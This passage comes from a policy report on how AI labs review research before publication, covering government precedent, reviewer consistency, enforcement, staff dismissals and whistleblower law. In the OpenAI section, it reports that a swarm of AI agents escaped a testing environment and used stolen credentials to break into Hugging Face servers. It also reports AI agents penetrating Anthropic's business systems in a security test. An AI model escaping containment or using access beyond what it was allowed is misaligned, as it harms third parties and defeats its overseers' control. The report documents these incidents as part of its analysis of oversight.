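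In 2019 five former officials challenged the whole prepublication review system in what became *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the rules covered too much writing and too many people, gave reviewers vague standards, and set no binding deadlines. The appeals court ruled against them. Judge Niemeyer compared the process to a funnel, since authors submit a wide range of material so that reviewers can find the small part that is secret. The officials had also signed agreements accepting review. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*.

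The court decided only whether the rules were lawful as written, not whether reviewers applied them well. The officials' experiences suggest that reviewers sometimes applied them poorly. Richard Immerman, who had worked for the Director of National Intelligence, submitted a short history of the CIA in January 2013 and waited until July for a decision. After he appealed, he was able to publish about 80% of what the agencies had first cut. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA employee, usually waited less than two months, but the agency took 11 months to review his book *Whistleblower at the CIA*. Niemeyer replied that every agency had set target times and that a few slow reviews could not make the whole system unconstitutional.

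### Are the government's decisions uneven?

The Knight Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review* calls agencies' decisions "often arbitrary, unexplained" and sometimes influenced by the author's viewpoint. The institute helped bring the *Edgar* case, so it is not neutral. The board's chairman, Hedley, defended the process in the 1990s, writing in *Secrets Speech Fig Leaves* that the board could not refuse permission just because a text was embarrassing, critical or inaccurate.

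The CIA's inspectors investigated the charge of bias in 1981, found no significant variance in how the board treated authors, and regarded the Turner article as an aberration. But they watched meetings and interviewed people rather than giving the same text to two sets of reviewers, so they could easily have missed the sort of disagreement that the NeurIPS experiments revealed.

Rebecca H. provides better evidence of inconsistency. Some authors resubmitted material that the board had already cleared, and the board now wanted parts removed. It sometimes insisted even after seeing the published version. This is close to the NeurIPS design because the same agency reviewed the same words twice. But the evidence comes from interviews with a few authors, and circumstances may have changed between reviews. She also reports that the board allowed very little under one director, Porter Goss, and much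 more under three others.

She replies to critics that people who sign secrecy agreements know they are agreeing to review, but she agrees that the agencies should use better technology and more staff to speed it up. In 2017 a congressional committee ordered the Director of National Intelligence to produce faster and more uniform rules by the end of the year. Unredacted's *SCOTUS Refusal to Hear Prepublication Review Case* (2022) was still calling for an update more than four years later.

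Some differences between formats are deliberate. The CIA's *PRB Manual* (2019) gives novelists more latitude than other authors to mention CIA stations in particular cities. It also usually lets book reviewers repeat facts from the book under review, because the agency's review board does not regard repetition as confirmation. These exceptions make sense when the hazard is official confirmation, but they would not suit a working attack on a chatbot, which readers could use just as easily if it appeared in a novel.

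### Why an AI laboratory is different

Government reviewers usually have an easier question. Somebody has often already decided whether the information is classified, and Niemeyer notes that most of the restricted categories are yes-or-no matters. Reviewers at an AI laboratory have to judge new findings that nobody has labelled, so they will probably disagree more.

The secrets also differ, because another laboratory may well discover a missing training step by running experiments, while outsiders cannot work out a spy's name that way. A long delay therefore protects an AI finding less. It also hurts AI researchers more, because publishing is a central part of their job, while intelligence officers mostly write about their work on the side or after they retire. Unlike a laboratory, the government can also bind people to secrecy for life and prosecute them for leaks.

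The administrative problems carry over better. A laboratory that reviews every format will also face growing queues and reviewers who don't know what their predecessors cleared.

### Keeping earlier decisions within reach

A group can start by keeping one file for each finding instead of one for each output. The file for the voice-cloning project would mark the training step as withheld and the three-second figure as cleared, give the reasons, and list every paper, post and talk so far. The file is hazardous, so only reviewers and project members should be able to open it.

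The file has to be searchable so that reviewers can find and follow past decisions. In 1981 the CIA's inspectors warned that the CIA would embarrass itself by forbidding an author to publish something the agency had already released, and they recommended a computer system to keep track. In 2006 the agency's director, Michael Hayden, told the board to treat past decisions like "Supreme Court precedent". In 2009 the inspector general was still criticising the lack of a searchable database.

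Written precedents also help with new findings that resemble old ones. Each needs only a few lines giving the detail at issue, the decision and the reason. Hayden wanted the same rule for everyone, so that anything declassified for George Tenet, a former director, was also declassified for Michael Scheuer, a former officer who had criticised American policy.

However, precedents spread mistakes as easily as good decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if they both chose papers by counting each paper's references, but they would still be wrong. A laboratory should date its precedents and let reviewers depart from one if they write down why.

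Reviewers can go further and approve claims that staff may reuse in any format. The CIA does this with résumés. Once the board has cleared one, its owner can adapt it for different jobs without another review, provided it reveals nothing new about their time at the agency. The voice-cloning group could do the same with the facts that its sheet already allows anyone to hear.

Harmless facts can add up to something dangerous (the mosaic effect), so reviewers should reread the whole list of approved claims whenever they add one. They also need to limit objections based on this effect, which Hayden complained could be used against "any sentence we choose". He put the burden of proof on whoever raised the objection and suggested asking who else could have assembled the picture. By that test, the objection is legitimate if only an insider could have, and probably isn't if anyone could have done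 it from public sources. This is too permissive for AI attacks, because having public facts already assembled can save an unskilled attacker months of work.

### Deadlines and second opinions

The agencies' target times don't specify what happens when reviewers miss them. Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, two former officials whose article Rebecca H. quotes, want binding deadlines, ideally of no more than 30 days. For a laboratory, the best default is to pass an overdue case to a named manager, as in the review procedure described earlier. The deadline, like the depth of review, should depend on how much of the material is new, so a talk that makes only approved claims might get a one-day deadline.

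Robert Wallace, a former CIA official who has taken several works through review, suggested a faster route for experienced authors, or "frequent fliers". They probably do make fewer mistakes, but the Turner article shows what can happen when reviewers are less careful with someone important.

A second reviewer can show how much decisions depend on who makes them, but only if the two work separately. At the CIA, two people read each case, but the second takes the folder after the lead reviewer has read the text and consulted other offices, so the first opinion may influence the second. A laboratory could instead pick a tenth of its outputs at random and give each to another reviewer who doesn't know the first decision. For the illustrative laboratory, this would take about 14 hours a year.

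When reviewers disagree, someone else should settle it. After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the organisers showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about papers the two committees had disagreed on. In 48% of responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline. In another 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the organisers now often look for agreement between the area chair who handles a paper and the senior chair above them. In a hazard review, the output should go to full review if either reader is worried, because the group cannot take back a release.

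### AI models as first readers

A laboratory could have an AI model do the first review of everything, including social media posts that are too numerous for people to check. A model can apply the same instructions to a paper, a post and a slide, so differences in reviewers' jobs and workloads would matter less. If the model has an 80% chance of recognising the voice-cloning step and reaches the same answer in every format, it has an 80% chance of catching the step in all three. Three independent reviewers, each with an 80% chance, would have a 51% chance of all catching it.

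The disadvantage is that anything the model misses will get through every time. Authors who can resubmit a text without limit may also learn which wording passes, even unintentionally. A model's answers may also change with the length or layout of a text, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that the model treats all formats alike.

Before relying on a model, the laboratory should test it on past outputs whose hazards are known, and count missed hazards separately from false alarms. Even if the model catches all 30 hazardous texts in a small trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. False alarms can also lead to many unnecessary reviews. Suppose 12 of the illustrative laboratory's 560 yearly outputs are hazardous, and the model misses 10% of hazards and wrongly flags 10% of harmless outputs. It would refer about 66 outputs a year for full review, and only 11 of them would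 be hazardous.

The model has to run somewhere the laboratory is willing to store unpublished hazardous research. People should also reread a random sample of what the model clears, because otherwise they would not notice what it cleared by mistake.

### Testing whether format changes the decision

A group can measure its consistency by sending the same finding through review in several formats. It might choose 30 old findings, half of which contain a detail that reviewers once withheld but that is now harmless, for example because the company has fixed the flaw. Someone then writes up each finding as a short paper, a blog post and a slide. Any sensitive detail must appear in all three, because otherwise reviewers could be right to treat them differently.

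Each version goes to a different reviewer, and the paper also goes to a second one, so that no reviewer sees the same finding twice. That makes 120 first passes, or 30 hours of work. Reviewers should know that the group runs such tests, but not which outputs are part of one. They record whether they referred the output and which details worried them, because two people can refer it for unrelated reasons.

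The second reading of the paper shows how much reviewers disagree when the format stays the same. Invented results might look like this:

| Versions compared | Findings with different decisions, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Paper and the same paper with another reviewer | 6 |
| Paper and post | 7 |
| Paper and slide | 13 |

Reviewers disagree on about a fifth of the findings even when both read the paper. Clearer criteria and written precedents are the natural remedy. Presenting a finding as a post instead of a paper makes almost no difference to how often they disagree, but presenting it as a slide seems to increase disagreement. If reviewers mostly cleared slides when they had referred the matching papers, they are probably missing details in diagrams or taking talks less seriously, and should check slides against the finding's file. With only 30 findings, the difference between 6 and 13 disagreements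 is suggestive but could still be partly luck.

The test should include plenty of hazardous findings. Nearly everything in ordinary work is harmless, so two reviewers who cleared every output without reading it would agree perfectly. The group can repeat the test after changing its procedure, with new findings in case reviewers remember the old ones.

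## How policies are enforced, and how they are misused

Review fails if researchers ignore the reviewers' decisions, even when the reviewers agree on every case. Most sanctions come after the information is public, so they work mainly by deterring future breaches. Sanctions also differ in which publication formats they can be applied to.

| Enforcer | Usual sanctions | Formats it can punish | How it usually learns of a breach |
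|---|---|---|---|
| Conference or journal | Rejection, retraction, a letter to the author's employer | Submitted papers, and earlier posts if the author then submits | Reviewers and readers complain |
| Vendor dealing with an outsider | No bounty, a closed account, loss of a promise not to sue | Any format, if the outsider accepted its terms | The outsider reports or posts the flaw |
| Employer | A warning, lost access, dismissal, a lawsuit | Any format, including speech | Colleagues, computer logs, searches of devices, the press |
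| Court | An order to stay silent, damages, loss of profits (as in *Snepp*) | Any format, within the limits of free-speech law | Somebody sues |
| Other researchers | Criticism, refusal to cooperate | Anything they hear about | Social media and gossip |

Other researchers have no formal powers, but their reaction can hurt more than a conference's. In 2021, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a paper by University of Minnesota researchers on sneaking flawed code into Linux, the widely used operating system. They had tried the idea by sending faulty changes to Linux's maintainers without telling them it was an experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned the whole university from contributing. The researchers withdrew the paper within days and lost credit for it, but copies stayed online.

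### Why informal breaches are hard to punish

An employer can find an unapproved paper or post by searching the web for the author's name. The employer learns of an unapproved spoken remark only if a listener repeats it, a colleague complains or the speaker admits to it.

If an employer would notice four in five unapproved papers but only one in 50 unapproved remarks, the penalty for a remark would have to be 40 times as severe for the expected penalty to be the same. An employer that already gives formal warnings for papers has little room for such an increase, and dismissing the rare person caught talking would seem arbitrary to everyone who had talked and not been caught.

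Severe penalties discourage people from reporting their own slips, a problem Conjecture avoids by being lenient about honest mistakes. Rules about speech depend mostly on staff agreeing with them, so a group that wants to cover conversations should put more effort into explaining the rule than into catching people who break it.

### Outsiders who break a company's rules

A company cannot dismiss an outside researcher, so its main sanctions are refusing a bounty, closing the researcher's account, and withdrawing its safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow its reporting rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service discouraged good-faith testing, because a company could suspend someone for the same prompts that a safety test requires. A company can ban an account over any publication format, a post as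 easily as a paper. The ban also stops the researcher from checking whether the company has fixed the flaw.

Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral disagreed over such rules in October 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's report that month, Cathedral's researchers said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

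These positions are compatible, because a bounty programme's rules can be stricter than the customs of security research. It would help to know which rule Anthropic meant, since the rules protect different parties. A rule against opening real customers' records protects third parties, and breaking it does some harm even if nothing is ever published, whereas a rule against publishing without permission mostly protects the company's timetable. A company that accuses a researcher of breaking "the rules" should therefore specify which rule it means.

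The strongest threat against an outsider is a lawsuit. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop companies from suing. A lawsuit can also publicise the flaw, as it did when the Boston transport authority put the students' confidential report in the court record.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

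The best-documented recent dispute over an employer's rules is about conversations and messages, not an unapproved paper. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

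About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it and was arranging commitments between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to human monitoring. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

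The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. OpenAI said then that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it added that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

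Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their side the day before in a four-page open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. The letter gives a separate account of each case:

- Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood during the investigation, when "internal policies were being developed in real time". Close contact with outsiders was essential to building trust.
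- Balesni discussed the work between companies with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. After opening a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

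All three denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

Korbak said separately that OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was the email access.

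A further explanation appeared later in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, in which someone had turned on disappearing messages. Constantin adds that the researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs.

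Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI had no legal duty to answer.

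### What the two sides leave out

In its public statements of early October, OpenAI named no document, recipient, date or rule. It also treated the three cases alike, although Wang's account involves no outsider. If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her partly over a mistake she had reported herself, which would discourage her former colleagues from reporting theirs. If it is incomplete, OpenAI could say so without revealing anything secret.

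The researchers' letter has gaps too. It does not mention Signal, Greenblatt or disappearing messages. It says that Balesni removed sensitive details, but not who decided which details were sensitive. He acted on "the understanding" that senior people supported the work, which is weaker than having their written permission. The letter's central claim is that the three stayed within their jobs and the company's norms "at the time", which does not settle whether they complied with the written policies.

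OpenAI could have had a clear written rule that staff must get approval before sharing internal information, while everybody who worked with evaluators routinely shared some without asking. Both the company's account of the rule and the researchers' account of the norm would then be correct. Such a gap is convenient in quiet times because work gets done quickly, but it also lets the company find a violation by almost anyone it decides to investigate.

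The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Someone leaking secrets would want them, but so would a careful researcher worried about a stolen phone. Deleting the messages also removes evidence that might have cleared the researchers. An investigator could see Conjecture's preference for speech over writing as concealment too.

The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A page signed before the work starts would be enough. It would name the evaluators, the kinds of information they may have, the channel to use, how long to keep messages, and a manager to ask in doubtful cases. It would also rule out discipline for sharing what it allows. Such a page would have shown both sides whether Korbak's exchanges with METR were permitted.

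The policy should also say in advance which devices the employer may search. Personal phones hold conversations with family, lawyers and possibly regulators. If staff think a manager may read these conversations, the exemption for reports to the authorities is of little use.

### The Aschenbrenner case

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on keeping highly capable AI under control. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for feedback some months earlier. He said such sharing was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed sensitive material first. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by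 2027 or 2028. He thought this was not confidential, because OpenAI had publicly given itself four years to solve the control problem.

Aschenbrenner believed the real cause of his firing was a different document, a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. By his account, which the blogger thezvi reviews in *OpenAI #8*, he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident and got an official warning from human resources. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed his description of its security.

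In both cases, employees relied on custom when they shared material with outside researchers, and said they had removed sensitive information first. OpenAI cited information handling each time and denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. By 2026 the company had had two years to write down what staff could share with outside experts, but the open letter suggests that the rules were still unsettled.

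Two cases are too few to show that OpenAI uses information rules to remove critics. Safety staff are also more likely than other employees to raise concerns and to consult outsiders, so even an employer that enforced its rules impartially would catch a disproportionate number of them. A fairer test would compare how OpenAI treated safety staff with how it treated employees who had shared similar material for recruiting or sales. An answer to the lawmakers' question about other dismissals could provide part of that comparison.

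### Google's review of sensitive topics

Employers can also misuse a policy before anyone breaks it, by calling a finding risky when it is only embarrassing. The fullest evidence is *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), in which Reuters described internal documents on a new "sensitive topics" review. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. The review also covered China, the oil industry and recommendation systems, which are central to YouTube.

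Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A draft paper on recommendation systems warned that they could spread disinformation and contribute to political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and the published version emphasised that such systems could promote accurate information and fairness. Cutting such a warning does not prevent misuse, because readers could not have used it to attack anything.

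Earlier that month, Google had parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from internet text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that they had ignored relevant recent work.

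Gebru objected that Google would not tell her who had reviewed the paper or give her the criticism in writing. She said she would discuss a leaving date if the company did not meet certain conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, while Gebru says it fired her.

Google had a legitimate interest in checking papers that carried its name, and a late submission does breach procedure. But a weak literature review is usually a matter for a conference's reviewers, and removing employees' names would not have corrected it. The demand to remove them makes more sense as a way to protect the company's reputation, and it failed to do that. MIT Technology Review described the paper within days, and by the time a conference published it in March 2021, far more people had heard of it than read most papers on AI ethics.

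Google's dispute with Gebru began over a paper, but the company cited an email as its reason for ending her employment immediately. She had criticised Google on an internal mailing list, and the company said parts of her message were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. An employer can therefore punish researchers for informal messages under other workplace rules, even if its publication policy covers only papers.

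After the controversy, Google's research division told staff in February 2021 that it would change its procedures and was testing a questionnaire to assess projects' risks, according to Reuters. The questionnaire was an improvement if it let authors see in advance what reviewers would object to.

### DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI

By 2025 the complaint had shifted from reputation to competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on Google DeepMind's six-month embargo, drawing on interviews with seven current and former researchers. One said they could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design published by Google researchers in 2017 and used in modern language models. The report also described reluctance to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals.

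DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper on flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to the company replied that DeepMind does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy. DeepMind said it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish.

The reply describes a general practice, so it does not directly rebut the report about a particular paper. If the authors had told OpenAI about the flaws and OpenAI had fixed them, coordinated disclosure would have been a reason to publish. Avoiding a quarrel with a competitor is a business reason, and it would be misleading to call it responsible disclosure.

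The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta now required an additional review before publication for papers from FAIR, its long-established research laboratory. FAIR had been known for releasing its work freely. Its founder, Yann LeCun, was reportedly upset enough to talk of resigning as Meta's chief scientist. He announced in November that he was leaving to start a company, so the new review was at most one reason for his departure.

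People who left OpenAI made similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage gave publishing constraints as one of his reasons for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. These are the views of people who had become unhappy with the company, and neither source includes a count of blocked papers.

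### Did the rules cover posts and talks?

Accounts of the Google, DeepMind and Meta reviews are almost entirely about papers. Google's review applied from the start of a project on a listed topic, so it could have affected every later output, but the edits that Reuters described were all to papers. The Financial Times and The Information did not report comparable rules for talks or researchers' own posts. Companies usually have separate rules for speaking in public, so staff were not necessarily free to say whatever they liked.

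A researcher who cannot publish a critical paper may still be able to describe its conclusion in a talk or a post, unless the policy covers those formats too. An employer that misuses a policy covering every format can therefore suppress a critical finding, rather than only delay it as it could with a policy limited to papers. This is the best argument for narrow coverage. It is stronger than the complaint about paperwork because more staff time cannot fix the problem.

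Policies should cover every format but apply only on narrow grounds, as the model clause does. Google's list of topics, by contrast, was so broad that it could cover a safe paper about recommendations.

### Keeping hazard review apart from business review

Companies have legitimate secrets, and no safeguard will make them publish everything. They can still avoid disguising commercial decisions as safety decisions by running two tracks:

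| | Hazard review | Business review |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Safety and security staff, with somebody from outside the company | Managers and lawyers |
| Accepted reasons | A named kind of serious harm | Trade secrets, patents, contracts, legal risk |
| What they may change | Details that would help someone cause the harm | Details that are secret for a stated business reason |
| What they may not change | Conclusions and criticism | Conclusions and criticism |
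| How long a hold lasts | Until a stated event, with a date for reconsidering | A fixed term, which expires unless someone renews it in writing |

In each track, the author receives written reasons specific enough to let them fix the problem or dispute it, such as "Page 4 names the training step that lets the method work with three seconds of speech." Calling the paper "sensitive" doesn't meet that standard. Gebru's case would have been easier to judge if Google had handed over its criticism and named the reviewers.

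An appeal should go to someone who is not responsible for the product the paper discusses. That person can test the decision by swapping the companies' names. If reviewers would approve a paper on a flaw in a competitor's chatbot but hold back the same paper about their own, the hazard is not their reason for holding it. For the ChatGPT paper that DeepMind reportedly blocked, the company would instead need to ask whether it would hold back the paper if the flaw were in the model of a small firm it had no reason to placate.

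Safety and commercial reasons for withholding research are hard to separate when a company counts faster AI development as a hazard, because withholding a better training method both slows other developers and protects the company's lead. A useful check is whether the company stops using the method too. If it calls the method too dangerous to share but builds its next product with it, outsiders have good reason to suspect a commercial motive, though the danger may also be real.

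Publishing yearly totals of withheld papers, broken down by reason, would show how a company uses its policy. Suppose a laboratory reports that it withheld 40 papers, six for hazards and 34 for business reasons. These totals reveal nothing dangerous, and they would make it hard for the company to describe its secrecy as mainly a safety measure. A dishonest company could still mislabel cases, so an outside auditor should read a sample.

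### Protecting people who warn the public

Even good internal procedures can fail when the people running them are the problem. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The letter argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing their concerns.

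VentureBeat reprinted the letter in full. It asks companies to accept four principles:

- They will not enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or take away earned pay or shares because of such criticism.
- They will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They will let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, provided that trade secrets are protected.
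- They will not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

Vox had reported the month before that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. This sanction covers statements in every format, including casual conversation, and applies to opinions as well as secrets. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI said it would remove some of the harsher terms.

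Critics noted that the letter came with few specific allegations. In the accompanying news coverage, Kokotajlo made only one, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Sherwood News suggests the signatories may have said so little because their agreements forbade them to say more. Outsiders cannot tell whether people under such agreements have little to report or are not allowed to report more.

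California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of this protection legal force. It bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other requirements. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and, at least monthly, update anyone who reports through it.

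The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate, but does not list journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face breach. A warning like theirs could qualify if they reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. Korbak's conversations with METR would be much harder to bring under the law.

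European law goes further in protecting public disclosure. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who go public if they reported to an authority and didn't get an adequate response in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Under the EU's AI Act, the directive also covers reports that the act has been breached.

The model clause earlier in this report exempts reports to public authorities but not to newspapers. That is too narrow for an authority that does nothing, or for a danger that no authority is responsible for. A group could add this to the fourth paragraph:

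> It does not restrict telling anyone, in any format, that a serious danger or wrongdoing exists, if the person leaves out details that would help someone cause harm, has reported it to the board or a public authority, and has not received an adequate response within 60 days. Nobody needs to wait if the danger is immediate.

The 60-day period is a placeholder. The wording lets a single employee release only the warning, while the dangerous details still need clearance. This limits the harm from the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken employee could alarm the public over nothing. A false alarm can embarrass a company and waste regulators' time, but the company is free to answer it, whereas people at risk can't respond to a true warning that nobody is allowed to give.
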